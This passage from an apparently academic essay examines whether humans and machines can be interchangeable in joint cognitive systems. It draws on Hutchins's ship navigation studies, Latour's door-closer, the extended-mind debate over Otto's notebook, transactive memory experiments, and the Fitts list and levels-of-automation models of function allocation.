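Even so, the members can't trade places freely. Newcomers start by taking bearings and move on to processing them, so sailors learn the jobs in the order the data passes through them. An experienced plotter has taken bearings and could do it again, but a new observer can't yet plot, so swapping the two would put the weakest navigator at the chart.

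This career path also helps the team catch mistakes. Seifert and Hutchins saw surprisingly many errors, but the teams found and corrected virtually all of them. A wrong bearing makes the plotter's triangle larger, and a plotter who used to take bearings has a good idea of what may have gone wrong. In one example, a novice had to say at noon how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour at 16:00. He measured out four hours' sailing from the harbour. A more experienced sailor saw that this left no time for the return. If the ship were already one hour west of the harbour, getting back from there would take one of the four hours, so it could spend half of the remaining three sailing further west.

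Seifert and Hutchins point out that a team has to train new experts as well as do its work, because experts leave and beginners replace them. This complicates open eligibility. An automatic sensor might meet every requirement for taking bearings, but if it took over the role, future plotters would lose the job in which they learned to recognise a bad bearing. A threshold for each role can't account for this, because it covers only how well the occupant performs that role, not how the role prepares people for others.

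### The porter and the spring

In 1988, the French sociologist Bruno Latour published an article about a door-closer under the name Jim Johnson. The article, *Mixing Humans and Nonhumans Together* (Johnson, 1988), offers a vocabulary for following people and things without first dividing the technical from the social. The pseudonym was part of his attempt to make the text itself work as a machine that illustrated his points.

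Latour's example starts with people who leave a door open and let in the cold. The owner could try to train every visitor, or could hire a porter and train only one person. But a porter costs money and may be absent or inattentive. A spring closes the door every time, but a strong one slams it, so visitors have to learn to get through quickly or risk a broken nose. A hydraulic piston closes the door gently, but people have to push harder to open it, which is difficult for small children, frail people and anyone carrying furniture. He uses the term "prescription" for what a mechanism requires of its users.

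Latour, in *Where are the missing masses, sociology of a few mundane artefacts*, quotes a handwritten notice from a door in Paris: "The groom is on strike, for God's sake, keep the door closed". The "groom" was an automatic door-closer, and while it was out of order, visitors had to close the door themselves. The task had gone from people to a machine and back, and Latour could describe every stage in the same terms.

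In Latour's example, a spring could replace a hotel porter only because Latour had reduced the porter's role to closing the door. Hotel porters also greet guests, carry bags and notice strangers. People often make a machine eligible for a role by cutting the role down to what the machine can do. The remaining duties then go to someone else or lapse, and the description of the new role omits them.

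Latour and his colleague Michel Callon held as a general rule that researchers should describe people and things in the same terms and should not decide in advance which of them is responsible for a result. This principle of symmetry extends a rule that the British sociologist David Bloor set out in the 1970s, that sociologists of science should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes.

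Some readers took this as a claim that people and things are the same sort of being. Latour's phrasing encouraged this reading, since he wrote that sociologists would find much of society's morality in objects. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), however, he denied that he meant to equate humans with nonhumans, and said he only wanted researchers not to assume in advance a divide between human intention and material cause. In this sense, symmetry is a method of description, and describing people and things in the same terms doesn't imply that they are alike.

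Latour reviewed Hutchins's book in the same symposium and thought it was not symmetrical enough. Hutchins writes as though the crew matched the chart to a world that existed independently of it. Latour replies that the landmarks on Point Loma, at the mouth of San Diego harbour, stand where they do because of the map, and that the same body of engineers and cartographers put them there. This is a good example of what the method can find, because much of the navigators' work happened on land years earlier.

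The British sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked the principle in their 1992 essay *Epistemological Chicken*. They asked how a sociologist could know what a thing contributes. Their main target was Callon's study of a scallop-farming project in Brittany, which treats the scallops as actors that may or may not cooperate. They argued that the sociologist must either invent an account of what scallops do or accept the marine biologists' account, which restores the scientific authority that the sociology of science had set out to examine. Callon and Latour replied that they were not granting intentions to scallops. They wanted to study how scientists come to separate nature from society, so they could not assume that separation at the start.

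The objection is strong where the scientists disagree about what a thing does, but much weaker for a door or a cockpit. Anyone can find out what a door-closer contributes by disconnecting it and watching what people have to do instead. Hutchins took training courses on several airliners and asked an engineer about the salmon bug. Accepting expert knowledge of the instruments didn't undermine his account of how crews use them.

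### Repetition and social understanding

Collins went on to ask which human actions a machine could take over. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), he and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguish two sorts. In a mimeomorphic action, such as a golfer's practice swing, people try to behave the same way every time, or would be content to. A machine can reproduce the action by copying the movements, without understanding it. In a polimorphic action, the right behaviour depends on the social situation. For example, someone who sends the same love letter every week has misunderstood what love letters are for. Collins and Kusch argue that only someone who has taken part in a society can reliably perform polimorphic actions.

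Closing a door and holding a marker at 128 knots are both mimeomorphic actions, so the distinction fits the artifacts in Latour's and Hutchins's examples well. It also restricts open eligibility, because a machine would qualify for a role only to the extent that the role can be performed by repetition.

Latour's review of Hutchins contains a reply to Collins, although it addresses one of his earlier books. Latour credits Hutchins with showing that people make hard tasks easier by repeatedly moving them into new media, until they reach steps they can delegate to other people or to things. Navigation as a whole looks like skilled judgement, but a step such as reading three digits from a scale does not. How much of a role consists of repetition therefore depends partly on how people have organised it. Collins can answer that people still have to design the steps and notice when a situation doesn't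 fit them.

Language models are a harder case for Collins and Kusch, because conversation is a standard example of polimorphic action and the models were not brought up in any society. GPT-4.5 nevertheless passed for a person in most of the five-minute chats that Jones and Bergen arranged. A defender of the distinction could reply that the model draws on the social understanding of the millions of people who wrote its training text, and will fall behind as their habits change. This is plausible, but developers can narrow that gap by training the model on newer text or letting it search for such text. A defender could also reply that imitating a conversation isn't the same as taking part in one. That may be true, but then the distinction no longer predicts which roles a machine can perform.

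The distinction is probably more useful now when applied to particular roles. Some roles, such as reading bearings, stay the same from day to day. Others, such as deciding whether a colleague's silence means consent, depend on relationships and unwritten local habits. A machine's success in the first kind of role is little evidence that it can fill the second, and general fluency is not enough to show that it can.

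### Unequal access and unequal needs

A capable machine may also lack information about the situation. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied this problem at a Xerox research centre and published the work as *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She filmed pairs of first-time users working with a photocopier that had a computerised help system. The system compared their actions with a plan of the task, but it could detect only a few of them, such as button presses. Suchman set out the recordings in columns, with what the users said and did beside the small part of it that the machine could detect. When users made a mistake that the sensors registered as a correct step, the machine gave the next instruction, and the users took this to mean that they had done the step correctly.

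One reply is that people in joint systems don't have equal access either. The plotter on the Palau can't see the landmarks, and the observers can't see the chart. But they can ask each other, and they know from shared training when to do so. Seifert and Hutchins list four things that help catch an error: access to it, knowledge of the process, attention, and a suitable perspective. Suchman's photocopier had almost none of them. Machines have gained much more access since then, so her study is poor evidence of what they can detect now. Her method is still useful, since anyone can compare what each party to a task has available and look for misunderstandings that neither could notice.

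Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who study how people use technology, object to treating people and tools as equals for a different reason. Their book *Acting with Technology* (2006) draws on activity theory, a school of psychology that began in the Soviet Union. In this theory, an activity exists because someone has a need and pursues something that would meet it. Tools shape the activity but don't have needs. Kaptelinin and Nardi accept that things can have agency in weaker senses, because a thing can produce effects and can carry out an intention that someone has delegated to it. The door-closer does both, as part of an activity that exists because people need to keep out the cold.

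Nardi had earlier criticised distributed cognition for treating people and artifacts as equivalent parts of a system. This isn't quite fair to Hutchins, who asks how information passes through both but never concludes that both do the same thing with it. In passages that Latour quotes from *Cognition in the Wild*, people are the "glue" that holds the hardware together, and the thinker is "a very special medium" that can coordinate the other media. Hutchins thus distinguishes people from artifacts by their ability to coordinate. That distinction worked for compasses and charts, but software now coordinates people too. Needs are a firmer basis for the distinction, though they matter mainly to roles that involve deciding what the activity is for. Taking bearings isn't such a role, so a sensor can do it without having needs.

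### When machines are active members

Distributed cognition and Latour's symmetry clearly support kind-neutral description, since both describe people and artifacts as parts of one system. Their cases support open eligibility for some roles, usually narrow ones that people have already simplified, but offer very little support for interchangeability. The artifacts in these cases also do only what people have set them up to do, whereas an AI agent can choose what to say next and to whom.

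Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, extend the study of groups to such agents. They describe a group as a network whose nodes are people or AI agents and whose links carry messages. Following earlier work by Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues, they list three ways a mixed group differs from an all-human one. Machines behave differently from people, people behave differently towards machines, and people behave differently towards one another when machines are present.

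*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes a 2019 experiment that isolated the second difference. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. The partner was either a person or a bot, and the researchers either told players the truth about which it was or misled them. The bots were better than people at getting the other player to cooperate, but lost this advantage when players learned that they were bots. A joint system's performance can thus depend on what the other members believe about an occupant, as well as on what the occupant can do. The bots are old, so the size of the effect may well differ for current systems.

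The third difference resembles Latour's point about prescription. In a 2023 experiment that the same review describes, Shirado and colleagues had pairs of people drive robotic vehicles by remote control and gave some of them automatic braking or steering. The researchers recorded who gave way over successive rounds, and kept recording after they switched the assistance off. They found effects on reciprocity between the drivers. An assessor who only compared immediate performance with and without the machine could miss such a change in how people treat each other.

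Hemmatian and colleagues argue that people and AI agents are not interchangeable in one position, the hub, which is the node with most of the links. An AI hub can pass on more messages, and faster, so the group agrees sooner. This helps with easy problems, but when a problem has many tempting, inferior answers, the group may settle on one of them too early. A human hub is slower, but can notice anomalies and be held responsible for the outcome. They base this conjecture largely on studies of all-human and all-AI groups, and newer AI systems may be better at spotting anomalies. The difference in speed will probably last longer. AI agents can also be copied, so nearly identical agents might fill several positions that look independent, and the group would lose much of its variety even though its list of roles stayed the same.

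Differences between members can also be an advantage. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, mixed groups in one creative task kept their ideas varied for longer than all-AI groups did, and human-AI panels made better medical diagnoses than either people or AI alone when the two made different errors. If such a panel counts every vote equally, a doctor and a model can swap seats without changing the result, which technically satisfies interchangeability. But neither can replace the other, since a second copy of the model in the doctor's place, for example, would repeat the first one's mistakes.

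To test their claim about hubs, Hemmatian and colleagues propose putting either a person or an AI agent in the same position while keeping the rest of the network the same. This would measure the effect of replacing one occupant. A test of interchangeability would start with a person at the hub and an AI agent at the edge, then swap them. The group would need to face both easy and hard problems because, on the account above, the AI hub should do better on the easy ones and worse on the hard ones. Averaging the results across both could make the two arrangements look equal.

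## The extended mind and thinking with others

Studies of cockpits and ships examine how a whole group remembers or calculates, while the theory of the extended mind concerns how much of one person's surroundings belongs to that person's mind. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes the two traditions in much the same way. The extended mind is an extreme case of assigning roles by function, because the role is that of a belief. If ink on paper can be part of someone's belief, there seems to be little reason to exclude something from a more ordinary role just because it is an object.

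### Otto and his notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally or press a button to rotate it on the screen. According to measurements cited in the paper, a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds mentally and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, rather than to place it. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's work would seem to be part of the player's thinking, and they argue that the button differs from the implant only in location.

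Under Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, a process outside the head counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside it. They then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street too.

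1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide what she did.
2. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for him as Inga's memory does for her.
3. Information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, wherever it is.
4. So Otto also believed it before he looked, and his belief is partly in the notebook.

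Clark and Chalmers defend the comparison by looking at how people explain actions. Saying that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and then read it, would put the same extra step into the explanation of almost everything he does. That step would add as little as saying that Inga consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin of Otto, identical from the skin inwards, whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and only the notebook can explain why he and Otto go to different places.

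Functionalists already held that a mental state can be made of different materials, and the third step adds that it can be in different places. Clark and Chalmers accept that many people wouldn't use the word "belief" this broadly, but they recommend doing so because it groups cases that work alike.

They don't count everything a person could look up as a belief. They list four features of Otto's case:

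- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. A tourist who consults a guidebook once lacks the first feature. Smart (2017) points out in *Extended Cognition and the Internet* that a smartphone may be in its owner's pocket while the information is out of reach because there is no signal, so access has to mean access to the information rather than to the device.

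These features concern Otto's relationship with the notebook and its history. A guidebook might well contain more accurate addresses than his notes, but it isn't his memory unless he comes to rely on it. Testing the notebook on its own therefore can't establish that it fills the role of memory, just as examining an auditor alone can't establish that the auditor is independent.

Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why another person couldn't play the role that the notebook plays for Otto. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might do so for the other. They also mention a secretary, an accountant, and a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. The relationship must involve a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. However, in a later version of the conditions, quoted by Smart, Clark says that the user should not normally scrutinise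 the information critically, "unlike the opinions of other people". Most colleagues and spouses would then not qualify. Someone who accepts everything a partner says also can't use the partner to catch mistakes, as the plotter on a navy ship does when a bearing is doubtful.

### Coupled to a mind, or part of one

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that two things can affect each other closely without one being part of the other. For example, a nerve makes a muscle contract but is not part of the muscle. They call the step from "coupled to a thinker" to "part of the thinking" the coupling-constitution fallacy. They say this reasoning would also make a rock part of someone's memory if that person always carried, used and trusted it.

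Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006). He agrees that a pencil doesn't think, but neither does a single neuron, and neurons are still part of thinking. He asks instead whether the object is part of a larger process that is cognitive as a whole. Adams (a different Adams) and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy. They seem to be right in Otto's case, since Clark and Chalmers rely on what the notebook does for him as well as on how closely he is attached to it. The notebook gives him the museum's address, which a rock couldn't do however much he trusted it.

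Adams and Aizawa also propose their own condition, that cognitive states must involve non-derived content, meaning content that doesn't come from a social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, and the words in Otto's notebook get their meaning the same way. Inga's brain states don't depend on any such agreement. However, the condition rules out only processes that have no non-derived content, and Adams and Aizawa leave open how much each state needs. A defender of the extended mind can therefore say that Otto's remembering meets the condition, because it involves his brain as well as the notebook.

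Their empirical argument is that brains process information by different principles from tools. Their evidence was that brains could handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, whereas phones, computers and other consumer electronics could not. Computers can now do all three, so these differences in ability no longer support the claim, although computers may still work by different principles from brains.

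Robert Rupert, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), denies that the notebook plays the role of memory, because human memory has features that a notebook lacks. If Inga has learned that a friend lives in Leeds, the old address makes it harder for her to learn that the friend has moved to York. Otto just crosses out one word and writes another. People also tend to remember things better when they have worked them out for themselves, while a notebook preserves everything equally well. Rupert concludes that human memory and the notebook are different kinds of thing, so the analogy with Inga can't show that Otto's belief extends into the notebook.

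One can reply that these features aren't essential to memory. If Inga stopped confusing old addresses with new ones, she would still have a memory, and arguably a better one. This reply describes the role of memory in less detail, as storing information and supplying it when needed.

Mark Sprevak argued in *Extended Cognition and Functionalism* (2009) that a coarse description counts far too much as part of the mind. Functionalists want to allow for Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours, perhaps storing memories as ink marks in their heads. A description of memory coarse enough to include such a Martian also includes Otto. But a Martian could also have an innate ability to calculate dates in the Mayan calendar, which would be part of its mind even if it had never used it. By the same reasoning, a program on someone's office computer that calculates these dates would be part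 of that person's mind, even if they had never run it. Clark and Chalmers's conditions would exclude the program, but Sprevak objected that people don't impose such conditions on what is inside a head. He thought the conclusion so implausible that it counted against functionalism.

Whether two things play the same role therefore depends on how finely we describe the role. Philosophers have no agreed way to choose the level of detail for "belief", but people who set up a joint system usually have a purpose that helps them choose. If Otto only needs to get to the museum, the notebook is good enough. In 2002 the museum moved to Queens for two years while builders worked on 53rd Street. On hearing this, Inga would probably also have reconsidered her plan for lunch near the old building, while Otto would have had to find and correct every entry that depended on the address. For someone who planned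 many outings, the role would include this kind of updating.

### From likeness to complementarity

The Australian philosopher John Sutton proposed a "second wave" of extended-mind theory that doesn't require inner and outer resources to be alike. Marks on paper stay as they are, and people can copy, rearrange and share them, while brains tend to blend and rebuild what they store. In Sutton's view, differences like these make writing useful to a thinker. This is complementarity, in which unlike parts contribute by doing different things. According to *Enacting Media*, Clark had also stressed that external structures complement what the brain can do. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Clark and Robert Wilson, who describe inner and outer contributions as "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary".

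This answers Rupert's objection, since the differences he found no longer count against extension. But it gives up the premise that the notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory, which was the original reason for calling the entry a belief. It then needs another way to distinguish part of a person's thinking from a useful aid. It also makes the parts less likely to be interchangeable, because two parts that each do what the other can't will usually do worse if they swap roles.

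The philosopher Carl Craver's test of mutual manipulability is one way to separate a mechanism's components from its background conditions. Something is a component if changing it changes what the mechanism does, and changing what the mechanism does also changes it. Suppose Otto reads his notebook under a street lamp. Switching off the lamp stops him from finding the address, but getting him to look up an address doesn't change the lamp, so the lamp is a background condition. Changing the notebook entry sends him to a different street, and getting him to learn a new address changes the notebook, so the notebook counts as a component. The result is less clear if he only reads the notebook, since reading doesn't change what is written in it.

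*Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* applies the test to people and language models. Researchers would change the model's memory or training and measure the effect on the person's reasoning, then change the person's goals or prompts and measure the effect on the model. The paper has no results, but the experiments would be fairly easy to carry out. The test is probably too weak on its own, because nearly every exchange would pass. Two strangers arguing on the telephone change each other's behaviour, but that doesn't make either one part of the other's mind. The proposal therefore also requires a high degree of integration on eight dimensions that Richard Heersmink developed for comparing people's relationships with artifacts. They include how much someone trusts the artifact and how far it has been adapted to that person.

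### Remembering with other people

Psychologists have tested whether people remember better together. In *Collective Memory* (1997), Mary Susan Weldon and Krystal Bellinger compared groups of three who recalled material together with "nominal" groups, whose three members recalled it separately. A nominal group's score is the number of different items its members recall between them. Suppose three people working alone recall 16, 15 and 14 words from a list, and the nominal group's score is 28. If three similar people working together recall 22, they have done better than an individual but worse than the nominal group.

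Weldon and Bellinger found that people recalling together remember more than a typical individual but less than the same number of people working separately. Psychologists call this loss collaborative inhibition. A common explanation is that people have their own ways of searching their memories, and hearing someone else's answers interrupts the search. Comparing a human-AI pair only with the person alone would miss a loss of this sort.

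Those groups were recalling material unrelated to a shared life. In *We Remember, We Forget* (2011), Celia Harris and colleagues studied 12 older married couples. The couples recalled a word list, a list related to their shared past, and, in an interview, events from their lives, first separately and then together two weeks later. Some couples showed collaborative inhibition, but others recalled more together than their separate efforts would predict. How a couple worked together, especially whether they used a joint strategy, helped predict how well they did.

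The study included only twelve couples, and because they always recalled things separately first, practice may explain part of the improvement. But the conversations do show how two people can reach an answer together. One couple was trying to remember a show from their honeymoon. The wife couldn't think of the title but remembered that John Hanson was in it, which prompted her husband to say "Desert Song". Neither had produced the title before she mentioned Hanson, so we can't credit the answer to him alone.

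*Transactive Memory Reconstructed* defends the idea that memory can extend to other people, on the grounds that people reconstruct memories together, but questions whether phones and the internet extend memory. This reverses the usual view that a notebook is an easy case of extended memory and a spouse is a hard one. Unlike a notebook, which supplies entries its owner has already made, a spouse can respond to part of a memory by supplying the rest.

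Couples also divide up what they remember. The American psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory. Each member of a group remembers some things and knows what to ask the others about. This requires extended metaknowledge, since people need to know both what they can do themselves and what their partners can do well.

In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (1991), Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond tested what happens when someone else decides what each member of a pair should remember. They recruited 118 people who had been dating their partners for at least three months. Some worked with their own partner, and the others with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. The researchers told some pairs which person should remember which topics, such as food for one and history for the other, and gave the rest no such instructions. The pairs studied the material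 together without communicating, and each person then took the memory test alone.

| | No assigned roles | Assigned roles |
|---|---|---|
| Better memory | Established couples | Pairs of strangers |
| Worse memory | Pairs of strangers | Established couples |

The likely explanation is that established couples already had an unspoken division of labour that the assigned one disrupted, whereas strangers had no such division. In the notation for joint systems, V depends on the pair's shared history as well as on the assignment *a*, so it cannot be predicted from separate scores for how well each person fills each role.

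This is a reason to be careful about imposing roles on people who already work together. An office that tells its staff to leave all client details to a new AI system may disrupt an unwritten arrangement in which one person knows who pays late and another knows who hates the telephone. A team of strangers would have less to lose and might welcome clear roles. However, the experiment tested student-age couples in a single short session, not colleagues at work. Couples who kept the assigned roles for months might have adapted to them. Partners also didn't trade roles halfway through, so the experiment can't show how much a swap would disrupt couples who had adapted.

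### When the notebook writes back

Otto's notebook contains only what he put there, but a language model can supply a sentence its user has never thought of. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark emphasises what the two have in common. He argues that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people see the promise and the threat of AI.

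In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) argue that generative AI needs a new category. They imagine someone at a conference who calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring and starts to say what is wrong with his writing, but can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence. The opinion was the speaker's, but the colleague supplied part of its expression. Software that completes sentences can do the same many times a minute.

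Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term "midtended" cognition, between *intended* and *extended*, for cases where a cognitive agent intentionally produces something, a generative system's contribution becomes part of that intentional process, and the agent keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. This requires close interaction between two loops. The person writes, reads and revises, while the system repeatedly takes the text so far and continues it. If a person asks for an email and receives a finished one, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call that a conversation, but if the system keeps completing words or phrases as the person writes, it can be midtention. They also distinguish cases by how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written.

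Code completion was one of their clearest existing examples. Many programmers have since turned to agents that write whole programs from a description, which is a move towards conversation on this scale. So whether a model belongs in the category depends on how people use it, and can change from one use to the next.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that the usual signs of integration become less reliable when the tool is active. For Otto, ease of use is a good sign, since he reads his own notes without thinking about the notebook. But a tennis racket that sensed the player's intention and adjusted the stroke might feel like part of the arm while making corrections that the player didn't choose or notice. As the racket worked better, the player would find it harder to tell whether they or the racket had controlled the shot.

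The same problem affects their requirement that X keep a sense of authorship. They acknowledge that a writer might adopt a suggestion because it is what the writer was about to say, but also out of laziness or a fear that the machine's standards are higher. The writer could feel like the author in any of these cases, so the feeling is weak evidence of who chose the content. A better test is probably whether the writer would reject a suggestion that conflicted with the original aim.

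Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, argues that language models can be constitutive parts of extended human agency. "4E" stands for embodied, embedded, enactive and extended, four ways in which cognition involves more than the brain. He says the models depend on purposes that people set and should not be treated as autonomous moral subjects. But he says they also introduce purposes of their own kind into human activities, because filtering, ranking and generating text all direct people's attention. He discusses the worry that companies design many digital tools to serve interests that conflict with their users'. Otto can safely accept whatever is in his notebook partly because it has no sponsor. The automatic trust that was a condition for being part of someone's mind can be a serious mistake with a commercial system.

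Katherine Collins and colleagues propose that AI systems become "thought partners" that build and update models of the world and of the person they are working with. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, describe this proposal and go further, arguing that AI should be treated as part of the individual's own cognition. They want safety to come from person and machine regulating each other rather than from outside constraints on the machine. People would keep responsibility for setting goals, making moral judgements and interpreting context, while AI would recognise patterns, make probabilistic inferences and combine information quickly.

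It is hard for an AI system to be both a thought partner and part of the user's own mind. A good thought partner sometimes says that an idea is wrong, and the user has to weigh the objection. Clark's trust condition excludes most of that weighing. Gutoreva and colleagues warn of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over judgement without reflection, and they want users to keep checking the system's answers. But the more users check, the more the system resembles a colleague rather than Otto's notebook. Their division of labour also assumes from the start that people set the goals, so it isn't evidence that an AI system would set them badly.

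### Whose mind is extended?

Otto's mind extends into the notebook, but it would be odd to say that the notebook's mind extends into Otto, because the notebook has no desires. Clark makes this asymmetry explicit in his hypothesis of organism-centred cognition, which Smart quotes: "Cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound." The brain remains the core of the system and, for now, its most active part.

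The definition of midtention has the same structure. Y can be any generative system, "artificial or otherwise", so a colleague or a piece of software could supply the missing word, but X has to be a cognitive agent with intentions. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo deny that current generative AI qualifies as X, because it produces text with the structure of human purposes without having purposes itself. Their argument supports sharing the work of writing with a machine, but not making the machine the author and having the person supply the completions.

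Two people are different because each can extend the other's mind. The wife's memory of John Hanson helped her husband find the title, and another time his memory might help her. But each partner remains the centre of his or her own mind, so extending each other doesn't by itself mean that they exchange roles. Mutual manipulability doesn't identify a centre either, just as mutual influence couldn't show whether the thermostat or the room was the agent.

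Smart challenges the assumption that the centre of an extended cognitive system must be biological. Online systems can make use of people through the same devices that people use to access the internet. He calls the result human-extended machine cognition, in which a machine runs the process and draws on human abilities as it needs them. This reverses the roles in a service like VizWiz, where a crowd extends the abilities of blind people by describing photographs they send from their phones, in nearly real time. For example, a program that identifies birds from photographs might be unsure about one of them. It could ask a person what colour the beak is, use the answer to rule out several species, and name the bird.

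A machine could meet most of Clark and Chalmers's conditions in this arrangement. It could consult people routinely, reach them easily through an app, and accept their answers without checking them. A large enough crowd is nearly always available, even when some of its members are asleep or busy. Conscious past acceptance is harder to attribute to a program, though Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that people need it either. The main obstacle is that the program may not be cognitive, in which case it has no cognition to extend. Smart expects many materialist philosophers to allow that a machine could be cognitive. Someone who follows Adams and Aizawa would first ask whether any of the program's states have non-derived content.

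The reverse case is good evidence that a person can hold the supporting position, but weaker evidence that a person and a machine can swap positions. In the VizWiz case, people see for someone who can't, and in the bird case, a person sees for a program that sees badly. The human contribution is much the same in both, but a different party runs the process. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* presents human-extended machine cognition as a way for machines to use human abilities that differ from and complement their own, which is a reason to expect that a true swap would change the result.

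A system can also run a process without having the purpose behind it, as with the software that directs a firm's staff. In the bird-naming case, a birdwatcher or a software company decided that naming birds was worthwhile. So far as anyone has shown, the same is true of AI agents that hire people to do tasks. Otto's case doesn't separate process from purpose, because he both used the notebook and wanted to see the exhibition.

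A person who answers the bird program's questions also has aims, unlike a notebook. She may be bored, want more pay, or suspect that the photographs come from a poacher looking for nests. A machine that treats her as Otto treats his notebook will record the beak colour she reports but have no way to record her suspicion.

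## How human-AI teaming frameworks divide the work

Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms have to divide the work between people and machines, whatever they think about where a mind ends. They call this function allocation. Its best-known rule comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control that the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. The report has a short list of what people and machines do better, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce:

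| People seemed better than the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 seemed better than people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant parts | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
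| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who took the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

The columns compare abilities, although their headings name kinds of entity. The rule gives each role *r* to whichever occupant has the higher q(*x*, *r*), and uses "person" or "machine" as a shortcut for the score. The shortcut works only while machines' abilities stay the same. Fitts and his co-authors recognised this, writing that they "cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that by 2011 computers could recognise faces, learn from examples and answer general-knowledge questions. They still expected people to keep the work of improvising,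 reasoning inductively and seeing the bigger picture, an expectation that looks much less safe now that language models exist. Applied consistently, the rule leaves every role open to machines, although it is stricter than a threshold because only the better candidate gets the role.

In 1963, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts on such lists but objected to comparing people with machines at all. Later critics developed his argument.

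1. To compare a person with a machine, one has to describe the function in terms that fit both, such as speed or error rate.
2. If engineers can describe a function exactly in those terms, they can eventually build a machine that does it better.
3. So comparing function by function ends with people designed out of the system.
4. Working systems still need people, so comparison is the wrong basis for dividing the work.

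Jordan thought that people and machines were complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the related argument that human engineering tried from the beginning to make people perform as reliably as the machines it compared them to. In 1962, Fitts himself called his list "trivial and somewhat misleading", and wrote that failing to build a machine as good as a person at some function only shows how little we know about psychology.

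De Winter and Dodou reply that the list gave people the abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as judgement. That was a good answer in 1951. But a language model learns conversation from examples, without its developers having to write down how conversation works, so machines can now take over functions that nobody has described exactly. Jordan's contrast is also too sharp. We can compare a pilot and an autopilot at holding an altitude and at deciding whether to divert, and the comparison may show that they complement each other. More importantly, the list doesn't cover how the pilot's work changes once the autopilot is on.

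### Sharing a single task

Fitts's rule gives a whole function to one side. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that allows designers to share it. They divided a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation. Suppose two aircraft are converging, and an air traffic controller has to keep them apart:

- Information acquisition: radar supplies the positions of both aircraft, so the level is high.
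- Information analysis: software projects their paths and warns that they will pass too close in six minutes. This level is fairly high too.
- Decision selection: the software suggests turning one aircraft 20 degrees to the left, but the controller may choose something else. This is a middling level.
- Action implementation: the controller gives the pilot the instruction by radio, so the level is low.

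"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" adapts a ten-level scale from the 1970s to describe how people and computers share decisions. At level 4, the computer suggests one option. At level 5, it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before acting. Suppose software suggests an instruction for an aircraft, but the air traffic controller is busy with another aircraft and doesn't respond. The software does nothing at level 5 but sends the instruction at level 6. Both levels require the same ability from the software, so an ability threshold can't determine which to use. The designer has to decide who has authority when the person doesn't respond.

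Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to look first at how automation would affect the person, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. They said designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a mistake. This is an improvement on Fitts's list, but Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the engineer David Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They mention a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and what people observe in practice.

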